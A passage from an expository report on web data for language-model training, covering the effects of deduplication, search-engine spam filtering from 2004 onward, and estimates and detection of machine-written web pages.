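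Repeating a set of intermediate size did more damage than repeating a larger set fewer times or a smaller set many more times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model can just about memorize an intermediate set, but uses up much of its capacity doing so. The ability to copy a passage from earlier in the same text declined most. With 3% repeated data, models in the worst case performed like models a third of their size on a copying test, but the repetition reduced their effective size on ordinary text by at most 15%.

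Hernandez's team gave every model the same amount of text, which left the larger ones undertrained. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but gave larger models more text, again with 10% repeated tokens. At the most harmful number of repeats, their largest model (344 million parameters) did only as well as a model trained without repeats on 67% of the computation, so 33% was wasted. If the repeated tokens had merely taught the model nothing, the wasted computation should have been nearer 10%.

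The number of repeats that did the most harm fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for the largest. This suggests that fewer repeats are enough to harm bigger models, but the models were small by current standards and the repeats were exact copies. But Fang and colleagues found that repetition can also help. Ten passes through a strictly filtered corpus gave better models than one pass through a corpus ten times as large, once they had adjusted the training settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for both effects by treating repeated tokens as still useful but with a penalty that grows faster than the number of repeats.

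### FineWeb's experiment with old snapshots

These results seemed to support removing as many duplicates as possible, and FineWeb's builders expected that to work best. They started with 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots and ran MinHash over all of them together, working backward from the newest. A page in an old snapshot stayed only if no later snapshot contained a similar page. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens.

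The team then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from the result. It did little better than a model trained without duplicate removal and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

To find out why, the team looked at the snapshot from week 48 of 2013. The global process had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team removed duplicates within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on the kept text and another on the discarded text. The model trained on the discarded text performed better. The team also read samples and found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the kept text.

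A useful page often stays online for years, so a later snapshot is likely to contain it, and removing duplicates across all snapshots then deletes the older capture. The old snapshot keeps only text that never turned up again. Suppose 100 good pages each appear in 20 snapshots and 1,000 poor pages each appear in one. If a builder removes duplicates only within each snapshot, 2,000 of the 3,000 remaining captures are good (67%), compared with 100 of 1,100 (9%) if the builder removes them across all snapshots.

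Penedo and colleagues therefore reran the MinHash process on each snapshot separately. They also tried several lighter ways of removing the copies that remained across snapshots.

| Duplicate removal | Tokens left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 trillion | Starting point |
| Across all snapshots | 4 trillion | Little better than none |
| Within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Matched RefinedWeb |
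| Within each, then one page per web address | 5.6 trillion | Worse than within each alone |
| Within each, then one copy of each line | 4.4 trillion | Worse than within each alone |
| Within each, then one copy of each three-line passage | 3.7 trillion | Worse than within each alone |

They attribute most of the benefit to removing copies from groups that contain hundreds of thousands of them. Removing copies from groups smaller than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots, can do harm because it gives more weight to poor pages that nobody copied or kept.

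The experiment is better evidence about which pages to include than about the harm of repeating them. Suppose all the snapshots were identical, the worst case, which the team simulated with 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. A 350-billion-token sample would then contain each page 1.75 times on average, but a model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would see each page 100 times. The model trained on the sample gets the better mixture of pages and avoids most of the repetition, but a model trained on the full dataset might not. Old captures of pages can also make a model's knowledge less current.

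*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a compromise that may have a similar effect. Its developers removed exact copies from the whole corpus, then split the remaining 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each. If they assigned documents at random, two near-duplicates had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part, and a group of thousands would shrink to about 32 copies, one per part.

### Copy counts as a sign of quality

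A builder can get the better mixture deliberately by removing duplicates everywhere, recording how many copies each page had, and using that count to decide which pages to keep or repeat. Fang and colleagues tested several ways of reducing DCLM-baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection and measured its average score on 22 tasks and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25.

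| Selection | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Keep one copy per group, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random, copies included | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy per group, only from groups with at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Rank pages by copy count and quality score, then keep one copy of the best | 46.1 | 46.0 |

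Training on many copies gave the worst model, but pages with many copies were better than average. This helps random sampling because a page with more copies is more likely to be picked, and the sample is so small that the same page is rarely picked twice.

The pattern may not hold in less carefully filtered text. DCLM-baseline had already passed a strict quality filter, which probably removed many heavily copied template pages. *FineWeb2* found that, in French and most of the other languages it examined, its filters rejected unique pages and the most-copied pages more often than those in between. It then repeated pages from the range with the lowest rejection rate up to ten times, which generally improved its models. The filters judge the form of a text, though, so a low rejection rate doesn't mean that the pages are accurate.

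Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to passages. Their rule initially keeps seven copies of a 100-character passage that occurs ten times, but only one copy if the passage occurs 300 times. It keeps only one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more, however rare the passage is. On FineWeb-Edu, their full method raised the average benchmark score from 51.9 to 52.9, compared with 52.1 for keeping one copy of every passage and 51.5 for MinHash alone. These are small differences between single runs, so they support the rule only weakly.

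A copy is evidence about a text's quality when someone independent of the publisher chose to make it or keep it online, such as an editor who runs an agency story. Repetition is not evidence of this kind when a template prints the same paragraph on every page, or when one owner posts an article on forty sites, though the latter can look like forty sources agreeing.

Counting independent hosts instead of pages would help with some of these cases. In the 2002 crawl, the 921,374 pornographic pages came from only three machines, while the Tucows pages came from at least 199. But the "Untitled document" pages came from more than 31,000 machines and contained nothing worth learning. Fang's best selection partly guards against such pages by using the worse of a page's two ranks, so a page needs both many copies and a high quality score. The Leafwise article could still rank well, since a quality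 classifier may score it highly and its owner can copy it across forty sites.

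## How search engines have fought low-quality pages

Search companies lose users when their results are full of junk, so they had reason to find ways to recognize bad pages from their text long before anyone trained a language model on a web crawl. Between 2004 and 2010, researchers published several methods that needed little enough computation to run on an entire crawl.

### Pages that stand out statistically

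Fetterly, Manasse and Najork observe in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* that machine-made pages differ from other pages in properties a program can measure, so pages with very unusual values of these properties are likely to be spam. The link counts described earlier are an example.

The same three researchers list several others in a patent application, *Content evaluation* (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006). Long host names full of dots, dashes and digits usually come from a program. If every page on a server has almost the same number of words, software probably filled in a template. Another measure is the number of host names a page links to, divided by the number of machines behind them. If Leafwise Daily's owner keeps all forty sites on one machine, a page that links to each of them has a ratio of 40.

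An outlier can also be legitimate. For example, an online community may give each member a separate host name, so thousands of names lead to one address. Unrelated sites now often share the addresses of large hosting companies, which should make this clue weaker than it was in 2004.

### Measuring the text itself

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) used the words on a page to detect spam. They hand-labeled 17,168 English pages drawn at random from a 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine and judged 13.8% to be spam, although the crawler already avoided some spam. The table gives some of their measurements.

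| Measurement | Typical page | Where spam was common |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | about 5 | 24 or more: mostly spam |
| Average word length | 5 letters | 8 letters: half spam; 10 letters: all spam |
| Compression ratio | 2.1 | 4 or more: 70% spam |
| Share of the page's words that are among the 200 most common | 38% | Low shares |

Long words were a sign of spam because some spammers joined words, as in "freepictures", to match searches typed without spaces. A low share of common words suggested that a program had picked words at random from a dictionary, since real sentences usually need words like "the" and "of".

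The compression ratio is the size of a page divided by its size after compression, and it measures repetition. For example, the phrase "snake plant care" followed by a space, repeated 20 times, is 340 characters long. GZIP, the compressor that Ntoulas and colleagues used, stores the first 17 characters and then an instruction to go back 17 characters and copy 258, the longest copy its format allows. A second instruction copies the remaining 65. These take about 23 bytes, and GZIP adds 18 bytes of overhead, so the ratio is 340/41, or about 8.3.

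The team also measured how predictable each page was. From the whole crawl they estimated how often each word follows the two before it, then computed

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(w_{i+2} \mid w_i, w_{i+1})$$

for a page with k three-word sequences, where $w_i$ is the i-th word. This is almost the quantity that pretraining reduces, averaged per word and with only two words of context. Spam was more common at both extremes, probably because repeated text is unusually predictable and random words are unusually unpredictable.

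The compression ratio was the best single measurement, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam. A decision tree, which classifies a page through a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements, caught 82.1% of the spam (its recall), and 84.2% of the pages it flagged were spam (its precision). The team then trained ten trees one after another, giving more weight each time to pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combined their votes. Recall rose to 86.2% and precision to 91.1%. The combined classifier wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 good pages (1.3%).

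These results describe spam from 2004. The Leafwise article would have ordinary values on every row of the table, and language models learn to write text that scores as predictable. Even so, filters for training data still use these features. Dolma's filter, as He and Govindan describe it, rejects pages with heavy repetition or too few common English words.

### Scoring half a billion pages on one computer

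Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, measured how much a spam filter improves search results. They used ClueWeb09, a research crawl of a billion pages from early 2009. They ran 67 trial searches on its English half, and 81% of the top results they sampled were spam.

Their filter was very simple. It took the first 35,000 bytes of each page, HTML included, and noted which four-character sequences occurred in them, so "snake" gives "snak" and "nake". Each sequence has a weight, and a page's score is the sum of the weights of the sequences it contains. During training, the program turns this score into a probability p that the page is spam and changes each of those weights by

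$$0.002 \times (y - p),$$

where y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. Sequences common in spam gradually gain weight. An ordinary PC scored all 504 million English pages in about 48 hours.

The team trained three versions on different labels and averaged their scores to make a fourth. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random spam page scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

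| Training labels | New human labeling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 767 spam and 7,474 good pages from a 2006 British collection | None | 0.94 |
| Top ten results for 1,000 popular searches as spam, 10,000 pages from the Open Directory as good | None | 0.88 |
| 756 results from the trial searches | 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.92 |
| All three combined | | 0.95 |

In the second version, nobody checked whether the pages treated as spam were actually spam. Cormack and colleagues reasoned that spammers would target popular searches such as "britney spears", so nearly every page a basic search engine returned for those searches would be spam.

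The team tested the filter's effect on search using rankings that research groups had submitted to TREC, an annual contest in which groups run the same searches on the same collection. Removing the 70% of pages that the combined filter scored as most like spam raised the average number of relevant results in the top ten from 2.5 to 4.2 across 37 submissions. One of the team's own basic systems went from 0.8, the worst of all, to 4.4, better than any unfiltered submission. Removing pages at random brought no such gain. The filter slightly hurt one submission that had little spam to remove because it returned only Wikipedia pages.

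The figures after filtering are estimates, because the filter moved pages that TREC's judges had never assessed up the rankings. Three other estimation methods led to the same conclusion. This is strong evidence that text features that take little compute could improve search in 2009. The team released the results as percentile scores, known as the Waterloo spam scores after their university, so other researchers could choose their own cutoffs.

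A cutoff that suits search may be far too strict for a training corpus. A searcher needs ten good pages and loses little if the filter also removes thousands of others. A corpus builder who used the same cutoff would lose about 350 million pages, many of them probably harmless. Cormack and colleagues also used "spam" broadly, to include any page unlikely to be relevant to a reasonable search.

### Panda and the policies that followed

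Content farms got past spam filters by paying people to write ordinary sentences. The Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes 'low-quality' websites in search overhaul* (2011) describes Demand Media, which published thousands of articles a day on popular search terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down 'low-quality' sites* (2011) names Demand Media's site eHow as an example of a content farm.

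Google responded in February 2011 with the change later called Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) describes the targets as sites that add little value, copy from others or are just not very useful. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States and demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that users of a Google browser extension had blocked most often. Google had not used the blocking data to design the change, so the overlap is evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, though it doesn't show how many good sites were demoted by mistake.

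In April 2011, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and, in some high-confidence cases, began using data on which sites users blocked (Google, 2011). That data could therefore no longer serve as an independent check on Panda. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that the August expansion noticeably affected 6–9% of searches in most languages.

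Demotion reduces a farm's visitors, but it does much less damage when the text costs almost nothing to produce. In the earlier example, 100 articles drew 24,950 views and earned about $125 from advertising. If a demotion removed 90% of those views, the articles would earn about $12. An owner who paid human writers $2,000 would lose almost all of that money, while one who generated the text for $2 would still make about $10. A search engine would have to remove more than 98% of the views to make the generated articles unprofitable.

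In March 2024, Google (2024) announced three new spam policies and an update to its ranking system. One policy covers scaled content abuse, which includes AI-generated content meant to manipulate rankings. The others cover site reputation abuse and expired domain abuse, in which someone buys a lapsed domain to exploit its reputation. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google March 2024 Core Update*, Google aimed to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. The 40% figure was a target, so it is weak evidence of what the policies achieved.

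A page that Google demotes stays on the web, so Common Crawl can still collect it. Google's decision doesn't improve a corpus made from the crawl unless the corpus's builder makes a similar one.

### Audits from outside the companies

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (*Is Google Getting Worse?*, 2024) tracked the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected results from Startpage (which shows Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a basic research search engine that covers the 200 million most popular pages in the ClueWeb22 web crawl.

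They looked especially at affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. They also sorted the most frequent sites in the results by hand. The last column gives the share they judged to be spam or low-effort review farms.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Results that looked like reviews | Frequent sites that were spam or farms |
|---|---|---|---|
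| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 54% | 24% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 45% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 13% |

Only 2.35% of the pages in ClueWeb22 had affiliate links. Part of the gap between this figure and those for the search results is expected, because the searches were for product reviews, and honest reviewers also use affiliate links. ChatNoir's figure was lower partly because it found fewer reviews. But pages nearer the top of the commercial engines' results had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average. These are averages over many pages and can't predict where a particular page will rank.

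Google made eleven substantial updates to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared from the Startpage results within two weeks of an update, and two updates in August and September 2022 removed several of them entirely. The average number of affiliate links per page also fell after updates. Between updates, though, affiliate pages slowly regained their places, and some review farms came back.

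Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bing's most link-heavy pages started out worse but improved more, with the 95th percentile of affiliate links falling by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Vocabulary grew more repetitive on all the engines over the same period. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that search companies and spammers take turns gaining the advantage, which fits the evidence better than a simple yes to the question in their title. The study covered only one year of product searches, so it cannot show whether the same is true of other searches, such as medical ones.

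Machine-written sites have since become common in results for everyday questions. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 Bing searches taken from wikiHow article titles and checked the results with software that classifies a whole site from 15 of its pages. In 43.8% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a site with mostly machine-written text, and 63.5% had at least one in the top twenty. A search counts if it has just one such result, so the top-ten figure could be true even if only 4.4% of individual results led to these sites. On the other hand, the software misses text from many newer models, and fewer than a third of the sites had enough suitable pages to classify.

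Bing did little to demote these sites. Their median rank was 12, compared with 11 for the others. But this comparison covers only sites that reached the top twenty, so it would exclude any that Bing had pushed further down or removed.

The problem also affects chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the sources the chatbots cited were AI-generated.

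### Do search systems prefer machine-written text?

The software that selects pages for a search, called a retriever, could be biased toward generated text. A term-based retriever such as BM25, which ChatNoir uses, counts the search words on each page and gives rare words more weight. A neural retriever instead turns the search and each page into lists of numbers called embeddings, and picks the pages whose embeddings are closest to that of the search.

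Studies have reached different conclusions about whether retrievers favor machine-written text, perhaps because they tested different retrievers. He and Govindan cite work in which machine-written text outranked human text in question answering and web search, and another study in which neural retrievers favored it. They also cite a study that found no such preference in term-based retrievers. Both results could be right, because a language model tends to choose the most expected phrasing, which may bring a page's embedding closer to that of a typical question while hardly changing how often the search words appear.

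Machine-written sites ranked slightly lower than others in the Bing test, so it shows no sign of a large preference for machine-written text. A small preference is still possible, because the two groups also differed in their links, age and subjects. A fairer test would have a language model rewrite human articles without changing their content, then check which version each retriever ranks higher.

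### Search rank as a sign of quality

A high search rank is an unreliable sign that a page is good to train on. Rank is a free label that covers every subject, and search companies have worked for decades to make it reliable, but it compares a page only with others that answer the same search. The top result for "best anvils" may have had very little competition. Content farms also design their pages to rank highly, and in 2009 a basic search engine's top results for popular searches were bad enough that Cormack and colleagues used them as examples of spam.

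Search rank is a better sign of a site's quality when it is tracked over time. In Bevendorff's study, shops, social media and sites with authentic reviews appeared in the results about equally often for months, while most spam sites soon disappeared. A dataset builder could therefore record results before and after several ranking updates and credit only the sites that stay. This would remove many short-lived spam sites but leave some review farms, as well as generated sites that the search engine never demotes.

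Even a long record can mislead if a site changes hands. Of the machine-written sites in the Bing results, 67.6% had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023, and about a third of those had been unused or inactive before they filled with generated text. The address CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. A dataset builder who trusted the address because of its early years would also have included the later posts, so any rating of a site needs a date.

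## Machine-written pages: how many there are and how they are detected

The text on CGS.org changed when the site changed hands. A dataset builder could use a program that recognizes machine-written text to estimate when that happened and how many other sites have changed in the same way. Published estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from 10% to 74%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each study counted, and some comes from errors by the detection software.

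The compression ratio was the best single sign of spam in 2004, but Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that it is now little help in detecting machine-written text. Among the newly archived pages they collected from August 2022 to May 2025, those from months with more machine-written text were not more compressible.

### Two kinds of detector

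A machine-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are, while others learn from labeled examples.

Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, is of the first kind. Language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do, but a model that writes about an odd subject will still produce odd sentences. Binoculars allows for this by using two closely related language models. At each position t, the first gives every possible token v a probability p_t(v), and the second gives it q_t(v). The score of a text with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on is

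$$B = \frac{-\sum_t \log p_t(x_t)}{-\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log q_t(v)}.$$

The ratio's numerator measures how unlikely the text is under the first model. The denominator measures how unlikely the first model's predictions are, on average, under the second. An unusual subject raises both, so machine-written text on such a subject still has a low ratio.

If both models give "light" a probability of 90% and "shade" 10% at every position, the denominator of the score is 0.325 per word. For a writer who always picks "light", the numerator is 0.105 per word and the score is 0.32. A writer who picks "shade" a fifth of the time scores 1.68. Real texts score much closer to 1, and He and Govindan use a cutoff of 0.902 to classify single pages.

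Pangram, made by a company of the same name, is a classifier trained on human-written texts and texts that language models had written or edited, from which it learned the patterns that separate them. Readers can see some of these patterns themselves. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on web pages since 2023. Many people also use em dashes, so a classifier has to weigh many such habits together. Pangram has a free, open version, built on a small Llama model, and more accurate paid versions.

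Visokay and colleagues set both open detectors to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written English texts in a benchmark, then measured how often the detectors flagged other text. Any flag on a page from before 2022 is almost certainly an error.

| Text | Open Pangram flags | Binoculars flags |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written English benchmark texts | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Texts that people wrote together with a model | 94.2% | 34.1% |
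| English pages from before 2022 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, on .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| The same, on the most linked-to sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Pages from before 2022 in English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Both detectors made several times more false alarms on real pages than expected from the benchmark. Open Pangram's false alarms also tended to be on the same sites, probably because it was reacting to site templates.

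### From flags to a true share

Researchers can correct a count for errors like these if they know two rates. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of human-written texts that it leaves alone, or 1 minus the false positive rate. If a share p of all pages is machine-written, the detector flags a share

$$f = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

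Solving for p gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

For example, if open Pangram flags 20% of a set of English pages and has a specificity of 95.5%, the true share of machine-written pages depends on its sensitivity, which ranged from 66% to 100% across the benchmarks that Visokay's team used. The true share is 25% if sensitivity is 66% and 16% if it is 100%, so uncertainty about sensitivity leaves a wide range even when the count of flagged pages is exact.

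With the correction, a builder can fix the total but still can't identify which flags are wrong. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-written and the detector has a 1% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 sites, a detector that misses nothing would flag all 500 machine-written ones and 95 of the other 9,500, so about one flag in six would be wrong. A detector with a sensitivity of 72% would flag only 360 of the 500, and about one flag in five would be wrong.

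As machine-written text spreads, false positives make up a smaller share of the flags. If 24% of the sites were machine-written, the same 1% false positive rate would make only about 3% of the flags wrong, again assuming that the detector catches every machine-written site.

### About a quarter of usable pages

Visokay and colleagues used this kind of correction in a study of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. For each snapshot, they sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, took every domain in the top tier and a random sample from the others, and drew random pages from each selected domain. They weighted the results to match the snapshot as a whole.

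To estimate false positives, the team used the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 and treated nearly all flags in them as errors. They tested this assumption by running Pangram 4, a paid version, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which open Pangram had flagged. They used benchmarks to estimate sensitivity because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to be machine-written.

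The team estimates that 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varied widely between groups of pages.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| All, with at least 500 characters of main text | 23.6% |
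| Most linked-to tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The top tier consists of about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The bottom tier holds nine-tenths of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The gap between these tiers hardly changes when the team compares pages of the same language, length and type of domain. The two least linked-to tiers account for 79% of the increase since December 2021, but they also hold 71% of the pages. Keeping only the top tier would still leave machine-written text on about one page in nine.

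Longer pages contain more tokens, so the machine-written share of tokens is probably higher than 23.6%. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other comparisons, because the team assumed the detectors are equally sensitive to long and short texts.

The 95% interval around the main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty because the model assumes that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021. When the team let specificity drift continuously in a smaller trial, the estimate for the latest snapshots fell to between 9% and 22%. Nobody has labeled the newer pages, so a rise in flagged pages could mean either more machine-written text or more false alarms.

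Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8–13% of the recent pages that open Pangram flagged, so it does little to settle whether false alarms explain the rise. The methodology for the Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater and colleagues provides a better check. It compares open Pangram with the paid Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages from seven snapshots. The two versions agreed on 96% of pages and showed a similar rise, even though the paid version flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT. This makes a growing number of false alarms less likely to be the main explanation. But the same company built both versions, so they may share some mistakes.

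The estimated share of machine-written pages is least certain for pages without English. Open Pangram detected only 36% of machine-written benchmark texts in other languages, and more than half of the sampled pages without English were in languages the team could not test. The estimate ranged from 13% to 18% across versions of the model.

### Judging whole sites

DeGenTWeb, by He and Govindan, looks for sites whose informational text is mostly machine-written. It first discards pages with fewer than 200 tokens, pages that fail the filter used for the Dolma corpus, and pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. It then runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages and takes every tenth percentile of their scores, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier uses these nine numbers to label the site.

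The team trained the classifier on sites of known origin. The human-written group consisted of 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014. To create the machine-written group, the team had language models replace the main text of each page on 1,172 of these sites, leaving the menus and layout unchanged. The team also built 84 sites with two commercial website builders to test the classifier on sites unlike those in its training data.

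In 30 rounds of training and testing on different halves of the data, the false positive rate was usually 0.12% or lower, and the classifier usually missed no more than 1.5% of the rewritten sites. On the commercially built sites, it missed 2–3%. It rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished human-written text.

A classifier that sees one page per site misses 15.2% of machine-written sites, ten times as many as one that sees 15 pages. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the pages on machine-written sites and 5% of the pages on human-written sites, and classifies a site as machine-written if it flags at least 8 of 15 pages. If errors on different pages were independent, the detector would miss 0.4% of machine-written sites and wrongly flag about two human-written sites in ten million.

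DeGenTWeb's false positive rate is far higher than that because real errors are not independent. For example, it wrongly flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. That text appears so often in language models' training data that every page of it looks predictable, so checking more pages doesn't help. Even so, at a 0.12% false positive rate, only about one flag in 44 would be wrong if 5% of sites were machine-written, compared with one in six in the earlier example.

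The team applied DeGenTWeb to 117,069 English-language sites from snapshots between 2020 and July 2026, and dated each site by its earliest archived page in the sample. Overall, 7.3% of the sites were mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% for sites dated to the second half of 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025, and 20.9% for the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure comes from only 2,839 sites, and the apparent decline may be only because Binoculars misses text from newer models.

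These figures leave out sites that switched to machine-written text partway through. Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% showed a clear shift toward machine-like scores. When the team shuffled the dates at random, about 1% did. On one such site, employeebenefitscenter.net, the author's name and the subject stayed the same, but the posts became shorter and more formulaic.

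Many of the machine-written sites look like content farms. About 80% had a clear financial motive, such as advertising or selling a service, compared with 60% of other sites. The machine-written sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or ask for donations, which suggests their owners earn money from single visits. The largest group of sites sharing an advertising account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its posts to one invented author. At the two cents per article assumed earlier, the text for all 18 sites would have cost about $5,800.

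A site can be mostly machine-written without being a content farm. Plumbers, clinics and other small businesses often use language models to fill their websites, and some of the blogs that He and Govindan found had no visible source of income.

### Why the published figures differ

Bestvater and colleagues ran open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot as machine-written. It flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages have a date.

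Pew's 10% figure is less than a third of Visokay's 32.8% for English pages, although both teams used the same detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text and corrected for errors. They calculate that open Pangram would flag roughly 13–19% of all English captures without text extraction. They describe this range as bracketing the Pew figure, but the whole range is above 10%. Menus may explain some of the remaining gap. The Pew team used the body text in Common Crawl's WET files, which were more than twice as long as trafilatura's output in the extractor comparison described earlier. The extra menu text could hide signs of machine writing in the article.

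Other studies measure only new material. Dolezal and colleagues sampled at most one newly archived English page per website and ran Pangram on its longest paragraph. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of these pages as machine-written or machine-assisted. Pew also reports 35% for dated pages, but the match is partly a coincidence because Pew's figure covers the whole period from late 2022 to July 2026.

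Graphite, a marketing agency, examined 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were mostly machine-written, based on the average of three commercial detectors. Correcting for Graphite's measured error rates would lower this only to 49.6%. The choice of articles affects the estimate more. Each article needed a publication date and structured markup identifying it as an article, which site owners often add to attract search traffic, so Leafwise Daily would qualify but many personal pages would not. Human-written articles may also be missing because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out.

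The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) reports that 74.2% of new pages from April 2025 contained some machine-written text, according to a detector that Ahrefs was about to release to its customers. Gandon (2026), in a post to a web standards mailing list, quotes the breakdown as 2.5% purely machine-written, 71.7% mixed and 25.8% purely human. The mixed group is much smaller in Graphite's results, where Pangram found machine-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles and GPTZero labeled 6.4% as mixed. Ahrefs' detector may count very small traces of machine writing, so its 74% figure is weak evidence of how many pages were mainly machine-written.

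| Study | What it counts | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | Any machine-written text | 74.2% |
| Graphite | New English articles with a date and markup, early 2026 | Mostly machine-written | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page each, mid-2025 | Machine-written or assisted | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | Machine-written or edited | 23.6% |
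| He and Govindan | English sites first seen in early 2026, with 15 suitable pages | Mostly machine-written | 20.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Clear signs of machine writing | 10% |

By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 news sites that ran machine-written articles with little human oversight. The count covers only sites its staff happened to find, so it is a minimum and can't be used to estimate what share of the web such sites make up.

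Graphite also found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay's team found faster growth across all pages. A stable share of new pages can still raise the total share, but that growth should slow over time. For example, if half of all new pages are machine-written and new pages replace a quarter of the crawl each year, a total share of 10% would grow by 10 points in a year, but a share of 20% would grow by only 7.5 points. If both studies are right, something else must have increased, such as the number of new pages or the use of language models on pages that aren't articles.

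Visokay's 32.8% is the most useful of these figures for building an English corpus because it covers old and new pages in the proportions that Common Crawl collects, after the same kind of text extraction that FineWeb uses. Later filters could raise or lower the percentage.

### Machine translation and the 57% figure

Software was producing web pages long before ChatGPT, mostly by translating existing ones. *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated* (Thompson et al., 2024) examines 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that an earlier project had matched with translations elsewhere on the web. Of these, 57.1% belonged to groups with versions in at least three languages. Translations in the larger groups were worse, which suggests that software had made many of them. In languages with little text online, such translations made up a large share of all the text the study found.

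Some news articles turned this into a claim that AI had generated 57% of the internet. The figure covers only sentences that already had a known translation, so it leaves out untranslated text. It also counts the original sentences and any human translations, and the sentences came from crawls that predate ChatGPT.

The 57% figure therefore can't be added to or compared with the estimates above. Visokay's method would mostly leave out older machine translation, because it treats flags on pages from before 2022 as errors.

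### Detection as a corpus filter

A dataset builder could remove every page that a detector flags. If 3,280 of 10,000 English pages contained machine-written text, a filter with open Pangram's rates of 72% sensitivity and 4.5% false positives would remove about 2,360 machine-written pages and 300 human-written ones. This would lower the machine-written share from 33% to about 13%.

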